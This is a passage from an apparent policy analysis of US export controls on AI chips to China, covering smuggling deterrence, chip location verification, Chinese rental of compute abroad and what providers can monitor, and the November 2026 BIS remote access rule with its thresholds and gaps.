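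Under the Export Control Reform Act, a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. BIS can also impose civil penalties of up to twice the value of the transaction. Fines alone may not deter smugglers. One dealer on Epoch AI's list reportedly handled about 2,000 chips that cost $50 million from the manufacturer and sold for $103 million, a margin of $53 million before expenses. If such a dealer had a one-in-four chance of getting caught, a penalty of twice the purchase price would cost $25 million on average. A penalty of twice the resale price would average about $52 million, still just under the margin.

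Prison is a stronger deterrent, but only for people whom American authorities can arrest. Dealers in China break no Chinese law by selling the chips and can mostly ignore an American indictment. Prosecutions therefore put most of the pressure on middlemen in other countries and on employees of American suppliers. Smugglers can replace a front company in a few weeks but would find it much harder to replace someone inside a large server maker, so cases like Supermicro's may disrupt smuggling more than you would expect from the number of defendants.

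### Chips that report their location

Location verification would help the seller of a chip check where it is, which a cloud provider already knows about its own chips. The most reliable version uses the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it and sends back. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometers of the server, because no signal could have traveled farther and back in that time.

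Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to respond to a server in Singapore. The owner can delay the response, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner. To cheat, the owner would have to extract the chip's key and put it in another device near the server.

The owner can also disconnect the chip. A chip that doesn't respond may be in China, but it may also be broken, in storage or on a network closed for security reasons, so someone still has to check in person. The system would help most by showing a small inspectorate where to go first, and by revealing within days that thousands of chips had stopped responding at once.

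Location verification also can't show who is using a chip. If a Malaysian data center rents its chips to a company in Beijing, the check will correctly place the chips in Malaysia. The seller can't use it to turn chips off either, because that would require chips that stop working without regular permission from their maker.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location check on exported AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed it in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track the chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately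 Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster's account is believable because Nvidia already has software that reports which country some of its newer chips are in.

The bill doesn't require signals from the chip, however, so the Commerce Department could choose inspections or company statements instead. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 requires only "periodic" audits, which owners could prepare for, rather than audits that are random or at very short notice. The Supermicro indictment supports this objection, because the defendants allegedly defeated audits with dummy servers and false records. If the Commerce Department chose the weaker options, the law would add paperwork to a system smugglers already know how to evade.

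In November 2026, lawmakers were considering adding three chip bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a set of chip measures for the bill on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach three bills, one of which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

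The March version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require location checks on exported chips. If the final law keeps that deadline and passes in December 2026, exporters could keep shipping chips without the checks until the end of 2027.

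## Renting compute abroad: how much, from whom and what the provider sees

Chinese companies have probably obtained more American computing power by renting it in other countries than by smuggling chips into China. In spring 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that they were renting about 1 million H100e, more than twice its figure for smuggled chips. Most of these rentals were legal until November 2026, so Chinese companies had little reason to hide them. But cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, and the highest estimate of the total is more than ten times the lowest.

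### Who rents to Chinese companies

A Chinese company can rent compute from an American provider's data centers, in the United States or abroad, or from a foreign operator that has bought American chips.

There is little evidence of large rentals inside the United States. In 2024 Reuters reviewed more than 50 public tender documents and found at least 11 Chinese entities that had sought restricted American technology through cloud services. Four of them named Amazon as the provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services*. Shenzhen University spent about $28,000 on an Amazon account with access to A100s and H100s. The biggest tender, from an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China, was for 500 servers with eight A100s each, the equivalent of fewer than 1,300 H100s. According to Tan, the services these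 entities sought were in third countries, so the tenders don't show much use of servers in the United States.

Chinese companies can also build their own data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, which is still legal according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). This lets them use the chips without going through an American cloud company.

American companies' data centers in Southeast Asia probably matter more. Tan reports that the American hyperscalers are investing over $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The largest known project for a Chinese customer is a cluster that Oracle and ByteDance share in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. ChinaTalk treats the cluster's size as the biggest uncertainty in its estimate of rented compute.

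The best-documented deals are with foreign operators. Aolani Cloud has leased H100 servers in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025, according to *ByteDance's $2.5 billion Malaysia play exposes the limits of AI export controls* (2026). In early 2026 the two companies planned a much larger cluster of about 36,000 Nvidia Blackwell B200 chips, costing more than $2.5 billion (the counts are from TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls*). Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, has used around 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train AI for finance and science. Alibaba has also trained models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, but nobody has published a chip count.

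The table converts these deals into H100e, counting each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100s. The last column shows how long each cluster would need to reach Heim and Egan's suggested threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which takes about 2.88 million H100-days.

| Customer | Provider | Blackwell chips | H100e | Days to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | 36,000 | 90,000 | 32 |
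| Tencent | A Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 | 37,500 | 77 |
| INF Tech | An Indonesian data center | 2,300 | 5,750 | 501 |

INF Tech's cluster is big enough to adapt an existing model but far too small to train a leading one from scratch in a reasonable time. The other two clusters could train one within a few months. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia alone would have nine times the processing power of the 10,000 or so H200s it had received in China by mid-August 2026.

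### How much China rents in total

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range from 670,000 to about 9 million H100 equivalents, but the two ends measure different things.

For the upper figure, King starts with the roughly 20 million H100e of AI chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon sold from 2022 to the end of 2025. Subtracting chips sold to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million, and subtracting the compute that cloud companies have set aside for the leading American AI labs leaves about 11 million. King then sorts through a mixed group of smaller Nvidia customers and arrives at 9 million H100e that anyone could rent commercially.

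The 9 million includes chips rented by customers such as a German bank or a Texan start-up. It would be China's share only if all the customers were Chinese companies. Chinese companies would need about 240 deals the size of Tencent's to use it all, compared with 18 for 670,000 H100e.

The lower figure is the sum of the Chinese rentals that journalists and companies have reported. King thinks the real number is probably close to it, if the reports are accurate. This sum could still be too low, because reporters will have missed some rentals, or too high, if it includes clusters that providers have announced but not finished.

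ChinaTalk tried to allow for both problems with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain quantity and calculates the total. It gave each known project a range of possible sizes, narrow for INF Tech and wide for Oracle's cluster in Johor. It also included ranges for data centers in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, based on tenders and press reports, and a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. The median was 1,026,000 H100e, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million.

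The two estimates are closer than King's range suggests, but they aren't independent, because both rely on the same kind of press report. The three deals in the table total about 133,000 H100e, only a fifth of King's lower figure. Most of the rest must come from projects whose size outsiders know much less about.

A second article, ChinaTalk's demand-side analysis, estimated how much compute Chinese developers would need to train and serve their models. Its total for everything they use, 2.8 million H100e, almost exactly matches the total from the first method, and the two researchers hadn't shared their numbers beforehand. Its author warns that the approach involves a lot of guessing and that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out. The match is also weak evidence for the rental figure, because a lower figure for rentals and a higher one for smuggling would give the same total.

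| Source of China's compute (ChinaTalk, 2026) | Median, H100e | Range, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

On these figures, rented chips supply a little over a third of China's compute. That is slightly more than all Chinese-made chips supply, though the ranges overlap so much that Chinese-made chips could supply more. Rentals add about 56 percent to the compute Chinese companies have at home. King, using ChinaTalk's figure for rentals, puts the increase at 80 percent or more, which implies a smaller estimate of the compute inside China. Leaving out smuggled chips would explain most of the difference.

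The H100e comparison probably understates what rented chips are worth for training, because many of them are Blackwells, while Chinese-made chips may not reach their rated speed. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its finding that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute inside China.

ChinaTalk itself takes the opposite view, arguing that the signal delay between China and distant data centers probably prevents companies from using rented chips for large-scale training. That seems doubtful, because during training the chips mainly exchange data with each other inside the data center, and engineers in Beijing can tolerate an extra tenth of a second when checking progress. Delay would matter if a company tried to combine clusters in several countries into one training run. A reader of the article suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad are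 a bigger obstacle, which seems more plausible. Neither obstacle has kept Alibaba and ByteDance from training models abroad.

### What a provider can observe

In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) defend remote rentals partly because the United States "can monitor what Chinese labs are doing". How much a provider can see depends on what it rents out. If it rents out complete servers, it knows who pays the bill and how many chips each customer uses for how long. A company that provides only floor space, power and cooling for someone else's servers can measure electricity use and perhaps network traffic, but not chip use.

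Chip-hours are the most useful of these records. They show the maximum possible size of a training run, because a customer can't perform more operations than its chips are capable of. INF Tech's provider could be confident, without looking at any files, that its customer hadn't reached 10²⁶ operations in the first year. But many chip-hours don't prove that a customer trained a large model. ByteDance could use 36,000 chips for a month to train one, run hundreds of small experiments or answer questions from millions of users.

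Other measurements help to tell these apart.

| Measurement | Training one large model | Answering users' requests |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic in and out of the data center | A lot of data at the start, then occasional copies of the model | Small requests and replies all day |
| Traffic between chips | Heavy and regular across the whole cluster | Mostly within small groups of chips |
| Power draw | Close to the maximum for weeks, with short dips | Rises and falls with the number of users |

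These patterns are clearest when a customer does only one kind of work. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt problems and then adjusting it according to how well it did. These attempts use the chips much as answering users does, but almost no data leaves the data center. Generating text to train a company's next model produces a similar pattern. A provider could therefore recognize a busy public chatbot fairly easily but would have more trouble working out what a customer was doing internally.

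A customer that knows what the provider measures can also disguise its work, for example by running pointless calculations to smooth out the power draw. Hiding a run of several weeks on tens of thousands of chips this way would be expensive.

Network records can also miss data simply because someone carried it in by hand. Asia Times, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes four Chinese engineers who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers at a Malaysian data center to process it. A search of network records for a large transfer from China would have found nothing, but the provider would still have known that someone was using about 300 servers.

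These measurements don't show what a model is for, so a financial model and a military one of the same size would look alike. To tell them apart, the provider would have to inspect the customer's software and data. Tan notes that cloud companies can monitor what their customers run but generally say they don't, partly to protect privacy. A customer can also encrypt stored files with a key the provider doesn't have.

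Nvidia may know more about Chinese labs' work than some of the data centers that rent them compute. Patel and colleagues call it an open secret that the company works directly with Chinese labs to make their models run better on its chips, including Blackwells. Engineers who help a lab tune its model learn things about its work that a bill wouldn't show. The US government gets that information only if Nvidia shares it or the government demands it.

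### Customers behind other customers

The account holder may not be the user. In the Reuters review, the Chinese entities that used Amazon went through Chinese intermediaries. In the Shenzhen University case, Amazon's direct customer was a company called Yunda Technology. For the 500-server tender, the records show that a computing center in Hefei provided the servers, but not which cloud company, if any, was behind it. The US added the institute's parent university to the Entity List the next month.

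The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes how hackers use layers of resellers to distance themselves from the company whose servers they use. A Chinese lab could do the same with a shell company in Singapore. The provider can ask who owns the shell company, but it has to rely on company registers and documents the customer supplies. Virtual private networks, which route traffic through another country, can hide where the user is logging in from.

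Still, a provider ought to ask where the money comes from when a new company with two directors orders 15,000 B200s, though whether it asks depends on how much it wants the order.

A lab can keep any one provider from seeing the full size of its work by splitting it among several. If it divided Heim and Egan's 48,000-chip run equally among five providers, each would see 9,600 H100s perform 2×10²⁵ operations over 60 days, a fifth of the threshold. Splitting the training of a single model this way is difficult, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and links between data centers are much slower than those inside one. Splitting by task would be easier, with one provider used to produce training data, a second to train the model and a third to serve users. Each provider would then have accurate records of its own part but wouldn't know what the whole project was.

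Combining the providers' records would reveal much more, but there is no public sign that anyone has done so. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves companies based in China, and none would say. King isn't aware of any provider that gives the US government this figure. When BIS announced its restriction on rentals in November 2026, it didn't quantify the problem either, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). American intelligence agencies may have a better estimate that they keep secret, but there is little public evidence that the United States has used the opportunity rental gives it to monitor Chinese labs.

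### American and foreign providers

Washington can get information more easily from American providers. Surveillance of a Chinese lab under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act could cover account details, stored files and billing records, though encryption would limit the usefulness of what the provider could hand over. Tan considers it an open question whether the intelligence is valuable enough to justify continuing to allow the rentals. Chinese companies seem to avoid computing on American soil for this reason, so their most sensitive work is probably the least likely to be there.

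American cloud companies haven't been eager to monitor their Chinese customers. Amazon told Reuters that it complied with the law, which at the time required very little. Amazon had evidently been advertising for this business, but after Reuters asked about the tenders, it quickly changed or removed some promotional posts on its Chinese-language channels.

A foreign operator has less reason to monitor its customers and is under less pressure to do so. The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem?* (2025) reports that Malaysia's trade ministry regarded renting compute to foreign customers as normal commercial activity and did not regulate servers, though it promised to act against anyone who broke national or international law. American officials warned Malaysian companies against helping sensitive Chinese AI development. But a company with a large Chinese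 customer on a long contract would risk its own income if it investigated that customer too closely.

These operators do need more chips, and in late 2026 Nvidia began using that need as leverage. It required cloud providers to sell at least 51 percent of their services to companies with no ties to China, according to a Financial Times report summarized in ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026). Nvidia's sales staff communicated the requirement orally, and it applied worldwide. Later in November, Nvidia started asking "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, for a list of their customers and each one's needs before it would allocate any chips. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this to a report in The Information. Nvidia declined to comment.

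The 51 percent requirement is fairly loose. A neocloud with 30,000 chips could still rent 14,700 of them to Chinese companies, nearly as many as in Tencent's deal. Some companies that sell Nvidia's chips have gone further and refuse to supply a neocloud that rents any of the capacity to Chinese companies, according to two unnamed people who spoke to CNBC (Stan 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*).

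A seller's threat to refuse further chip sales is strong against an operator that wants to expand, but much weaker against one that already has all the chips it needs for a seven-year contract. The customer lists have the same weakness as the providers' own records, because a neocloud can list only the customers it knows about. Nvidia also has no obvious way to check the list.

### How dependent the customers are

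A Chinese lab can usually change providers without much technical trouble. The next provider has the same Nvidia chips, so the lab can copy over its data, software and unfinished models and carry on. Finding enough available chips in one place is harder, particularly for a customer that needs tens of thousands.

One provider acting alone therefore has little leverage. The invented lab from earlier, which could fall back on Chinese chips half as good as its rented ones, lost the equivalent of 12 months' supply over two years when nobody would rent to it. If it could move to another provider after two months, it would lose only one month's supply. Most of the leverage comes from getting providers in many countries to refuse at the same time. The United States can do this to some extent because nearly all providers depend on American chips, but each refusal makes a Chinese customer more valuable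 to the remaining providers.

Chinese customers were losing other options even before BIS announced its rule. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, observed in early November that they were running short of both chips to rent abroad and Nvidia cards they could legally buy. The biggest companies have spread their risk. According to TechRepublic, ByteDance is buying chips where it can and building up capacity in other countries.

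Renters can't stockpile before a cut-off as chip buyers can, because chip-hours can't be stored. But they can sign longer contracts or train the next model sooner. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) describes attempts at the first, citing three unnamed people. In the days before the rule, companies asked data centers about reserving capacity, and one major Chinese cloud provider discussed locking in supply. A reservation protects the customer against other renters and rising prices, but not against a cut-off by the US government.

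The long contracts also make providers dependent on their Chinese customers. Many providers borrow to buy chips and repay the loans from the rent. An operator that lost a customer like ByteDance would need new customers for 36,000 chips. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data center operators with Chinese customers are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have paused loans for related projects. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is about ten times the value of Tencent's Japanese deal.

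Most of these reports describe projects that never went ahead, and none names a provider that has switched off a Chinese customer's running cluster. The United States could technically cut off Chinese labs "almost instantly", as Patel and colleagues write, but the government has given existing providers until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to get a license or bring large rentals below the limit. Before that deadline, a customer with 36,000 B200s could perform 10²⁶ operations almost three times over.

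## Rules on renting compute to Chinese companies

BIS had long held that it had no authority over the rental of computing power. Its remote access rule of November 2026 therefore relies on the government's authority over chips to restrict large rentals outside the United States.

### Why rental was lawful

In January 2009 BIS advised that a company providing computing power over a network was not exporting anything, and confirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that a company could also let foreigners use software on an American server, as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology. BIS kept this position when it restricted AI chips in October 2022, so a Malaysian company that had lawfully bought H100s could rent them to almost anyone.

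In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, including those who came through foreign resellers. It would also have required them to report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal resembled one Egan and Heim had made three months earlier. But it did not cover a Malaysian or Japanese company renting out its own chips, and the Biden administration left office without finalizing it.

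The AI Diffusion Rule (BIS, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025) would have limited rentals indirectly, by leaving data centers in most countries with fewer chips to rent to any customer. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, it warned cloud companies that they might still need a license if they knew a Chinese customer was training a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Renting chips to Chinese customers for ordinary commercial training remained legal.

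BIS's May 31, 2026, guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries covered buying chips but not renting them. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, for example, needed a license to buy a B200 but could rent thousands of them from an unrelated company in Johor, Malaysia.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Representative Lawler's bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would change the underlying law. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items through the internet or a cloud service. The House passed it on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22.

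The Senate version also has support from both parties. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists its sponsors as Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons. The Senate had not passed it by early December, when Nanos and colleagues listed it among the legislation to come. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one, where the House margin suggests they would have a good chance.

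### What the November rule requires

The rule requires a license to export advanced chips, ship them between foreign countries or transfer them within one, if the supplier has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center that provides a lot of compute to Chinese companies. It covers companies based in any D:5 country or Macau, and companies whose ultimate parent is based there.

Under US export regulations, knowledge includes being aware that something is very likely, and officials can infer knowledge from a deliberate failure to ask. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects chip exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. This may be why Nvidia began asking neoclouds for customer lists that month. A supplier that makes a serious effort and is still deceived by a shell company has a good defense, so the knowledge test works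 better against careless suppliers than against skilled impostors.

A data center that already has its chips also comes under the rule if it starts renting large amounts of compute to a Chinese company, and its owner or operator then needs a license. BIS can require this because the export regulations count a change in how someone uses an item as a transfer, even if the item doesn't move. The requirement applies whether or not the current owner took part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster.

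An owner also can't avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign server. US export controls normally exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American content, but not when the supplier knows that the product will serve a restricted data center.

Data centers that were already renting to Chinese companies "face future export restrictions" if they continue without a license after the 90-day grace period. BIS will consider applications case by case, without a presumption of denial. It could approve one Chinese customer and refuse another, or allow a rental on condition that the provider reports how the customer uses the compute. This discretion could make the rule useful for gaining leverage as well as for denying access.

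The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose which products an online store displays or which videos appear in a social media feed. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption matters a great deal to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on such a system, and it reduces what Washington can threaten to take away. It could also let companies exceed the limit undetected. If ByteDance rented 10,000 H100s and said that 9,500 of them were for recommending videos, only the other 500 would count toward the limit, and the provider would have to inspect the software to verify this.

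Separately, exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. Companies based in the United States are exempt, provided the exporter files reports. A Malaysian company needs a license even for chips that will serve only Malaysian hospitals, but an American hyperscaler can bring the same chips into Malaysia without one. The hyperscaler, like any other company, would still need a license to rent a large number of them to ByteDance.

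This gives American companies an advantage in the region where Chinese customers have rented the most compute. Over time, it could move more of the region's compute into American-owned data centers, where the argument for renting instead of selling is strongest.

The Commerce Secretary can add more countries to the five, after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The department can also punish governments that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting imports from their countries or downgrading their status under US export controls. The department is using these governments' need for chips and the American market to get them to police their own data centers.

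### How many chips the threshold allows

A data center needs a license for its Chinese rentals once they exceed 12,000,000 TPP. That is about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800), or 95 eight-chip servers.

About 300 Blackwell chips reach the limit. INF Tech's cluster of 2,300 Blackwells in Indonesia has about 91 million TPP, so without a license the company could keep only about 13 percent of it. The table applies the same calculation to other known rentals. The entry for the roughly 300 servers that the four engineers with hard drives rented in Malaysia is based on an assumed eight H100s per server.

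| Rental | H100e | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The four engineers' servers, Malaysia | 2,400 | 3 |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 5,750 | 8 |
| Tencent, Japan | 37,500 | 49 |
| ByteDance's planned cluster, Malaysia | 90,000 | 118 |

All four would need a license unless the customers used the chips mainly for recommender systems. The limit on rentals to Chinese companies also applies in Japan, which isn't one of the five countries with the new general license requirement.

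The threshold is low enough to keep a lab from training a leading model at a single site. With 760 H100s, a lab would need more than ten years to reach Heim and Egan's 10²⁶ operations. But it could still do useful work. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. A lab with 760 H800s could repeat that training run in about five months. It could also adapt an existing model or serve a modest number of users.

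TPP measures how fast the chips can work, so the limit does not depend on how long a customer uses them. Renting 10,000 H100s for one day exceeds it, but renting 750 for five years does not, even though that uses over a hundred times as much compute. Heim and Egan proposed a threshold based on the total number of operations instead, which is closer to what determines a model's abilities. BIS's measure is easier to enforce, because an inspector can count chips without seeing usage records.

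A customer could try to stay below the limit by renting from many data centers. Fifty sites with 750 H100s each would provide as much compute as Tencent's deal. The rule therefore adds up compute across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Fifty sites connected to train one model would probably count as linked, but sites used separately to generate training data or answer users' questions might each stay below the limit.

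It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of a data center's Chinese customers together. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to compute for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes the total for "companies". If two unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 400 H100s in the same building, a license is required only if their compute is added together. Morrison Foerster advises companies to address the threshold and the method of adding up compute in their comments to BIS, which are due by January 19, 2027.

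### Data centers inside the United States

The rule doesn't cover data centers in the United States, because a license requirement applies only to an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. US regulations define these as sending an item out of the United States, sending it from one foreign country to another, and changing its use or user within a foreign country. None of these happens when a company installs Nvidia chips in Virginia and rents them to a customer in Beijing. The rule's summary refers to "overseas data centers", although its background section mentions data centers "wherever located".

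In its announcement, BIS describes the rule's target as data centers in third countries, and two weeks after the rule took effect, Nanos and colleagues still considered it legal to use American data centers from China. Tang and Tran write that the Remote Access Security Act is meant to bring access to computers in the United States, among other things, under export controls. But if an American company links a data center in Texas to one in Malaysia, its Chinese customers' use of the Texas site could count when BIS decides whether the company needs a license to send more chips to Malaysia.

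ByteDance would need a license to rent 36,000 B200s in Johor but could rent them in Texas without one, if it found a willing provider. This is a large gap in a policy meant to deny Chinese companies compute. Chinese companies have so far avoided renting chips in the United States, probably because of surveillance, but they made that choice when they could get the same chips elsewhere.

The gap has some appeal for a policy of leverage, because a Chinese lab that switched from renting in Johor to renting in Texas would depend on an American company under American jurisdiction, which is what RAND wanted. But BIS couldn't use its export rules to order that company to cut the lab off. The government would have to persuade the company to act voluntarily, or use sanctions or other emergency powers, which usually affect much more of a company's business than one cloud account. The Remote Access Security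 Act would give BIS a more precise tool. People who want to rent to China and keep control of the chips therefore have as much reason to support the bill as people who want to stop the rentals.

### Doubts about authority and enforcement

The rule controls chips, so BIS did not have to claim general authority over cloud services. Wiley's lawyers think the rule considerably narrows the 2009 position but does not overturn it. BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", since Chinese companies already needed a license to buy the same chips.

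The legal argument is strongest for chips that haven't shipped, because BIS can attach a condition before the buyer gets them. It is weaker for chips that a foreign company bought when BIS's published position allowed rentals. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of past rentals "significant but contestable". Opponents can also ask why Congress needs to give BIS power over remote access if BIS already had it. Supporters can answer that the bill covers more, including servers in the United States.

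A company would struggle to challenge this in court. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's work from the usual procedures for making federal rules and from the usual grounds for challenging them. A constitutional challenge is still possible, but a data center operator that depends on Nvidia chips may not want to sue the agency that licenses them.

The penalty for existing rentals has the same weakness as Nvidia's threat to withhold chips, because an operator that already has all the chips it needs might keep its Chinese tenant. It would risk losing Nvidia's support and replacement parts, which would matter more as the chips aged, but it could still run the cluster for some time.

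The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also has to enforce a rule that it did not write. It announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

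The arrangement may reflect doubts about the Commerce Department's willingness to act. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) recounts reports that the department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. According to the same reports, the decision to put Megaspeed on the Entity List stalled for months despite pressure from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others. If the reports are right, the rule could be much weaker in practice than on paper, because BIS decides on the licenses and can delay enforcement.

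BIS must now judge applications for Chinese rentals worldwide and for most chip shipments to five countries, and read monthly reports on the shipments it exempts. It also has to check whether data centers are counting correctly, with only a few officers abroad. The announcement didn't mention any new staff. Much of the checking will probably fall to Nvidia, server makers and cloud companies, which know more about the equipment but lose money when they turn a customer away.

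### First reactions

Suppliers reacted before BIS had punished anyone. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers already on order.

These halts show how much influence Washington has over new supply, even with an understaffed agency. They are much broader than the rule requires, since it allows licensed sales and exempts American companies in the region from the general license requirement. Suppliers may need a few weeks to work out what they can ship. If the halts last, companies in Malaysia and Thailand with no Chinese customers will also lose access to American chips and have more reason to consider Huawei's.

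Moonshot forecast that a year or more would pass between major models if it lost all its overseas compute. The rule may not cut off all of it, because Moonshot could still use small clusters, apply for licenses or rent compute in the United States. By early December the Chinese government had not imposed its promised countermeasures, and the grace period for existing clusters had kept the effect on Chinese companies' work small.

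### Rhodium's two scenarios

On December 2, 2026, Rhodium Group published two scenarios for US policy. In the more transactional one, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent American compute, but only through American hyperscalers. In the other, the government strictly enforces the limits on rentals, stops more chip smuggling and withdraws the licenses for H200 sales to China. Rhodium thinks the government has to close off smuggling and unregulated rentals in either case, because Chinese companies would otherwise have little reason to accept American terms.

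Under the November rule, BIS could approve rentals by Amazon or Oracle and refuse those by foreign operators, or it could refuse nearly all rentals.

Rhodium compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. The table shows how many times larger the American total would be.

| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
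|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals through American hyperscalers | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement would double the ratio in 2027, from 6 to 12, but limits on rentals could not do this alone. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that rented chips make up about 37 percent of China's compute, so removing all of them would raise a ratio of 6 to only about 9.5 if nothing else changed. The rest would have to come from less smuggling, fewer H200s and faster compute growth in the United States.

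The ratios also roughly indicate how much leverage rentals could create, assuming that total American compute and China's own chip production are the same in both scenarios. If Chinese production grows slowly, Chinese companies in 2030 would have 20 percent as much compute as the United States under the first scenario and about 6 percent under the second. Around 70 percent of their compute in the first scenario would therefore depend on Washington's permission. If Chinese production grows fast, that share falls to 40 percent. Losing either share would be serious, but Chinese companies would be that dependent only if Beijing allowed it, and its treatment of the H200 suggests that it might not.

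Strict enforcement gives the United States a larger lead in both columns for 2030, but the policy may also affect which column applies. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others argue that tighter controls speed up China's move to its own chips. If strict enforcement made Chinese production grow fast, and rentals through American companies kept it slow, the ratio would be 5 to 1 under either policy. Strict enforcement would then have given up the revenue and leverage from rentals without gaining the United States a larger lead. If Beijing pushes its chip industry equally hard under both policies, which is plausible given its record before 2022, strict enforcement leaves China with much less compute.

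Views on timing also matter. Rhodium describes a dispute over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls expect it to give the leader a decisive advantage soon, which would make the ratio in 2027 more important than the one in 2030. Huang considers it a normal step in the technology's development. If he is right, China's dependence on American compute has time to become useful, and what Chinese chipmakers can do by 2030 is a greater concern.

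Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is somewhere between the two scenarios, because the administration worries about Chinese retaliation and its advisers keep gaining and losing influence. Beijing would keep developing its own chips in the meantime. A Chinese company that got a license one year and lost it the next would have little reason to plan around American compute, so an inconsistent policy could leave the United States with less leverage than the first scenario and a smaller lead than the second.

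## Licensing or releasing model weights

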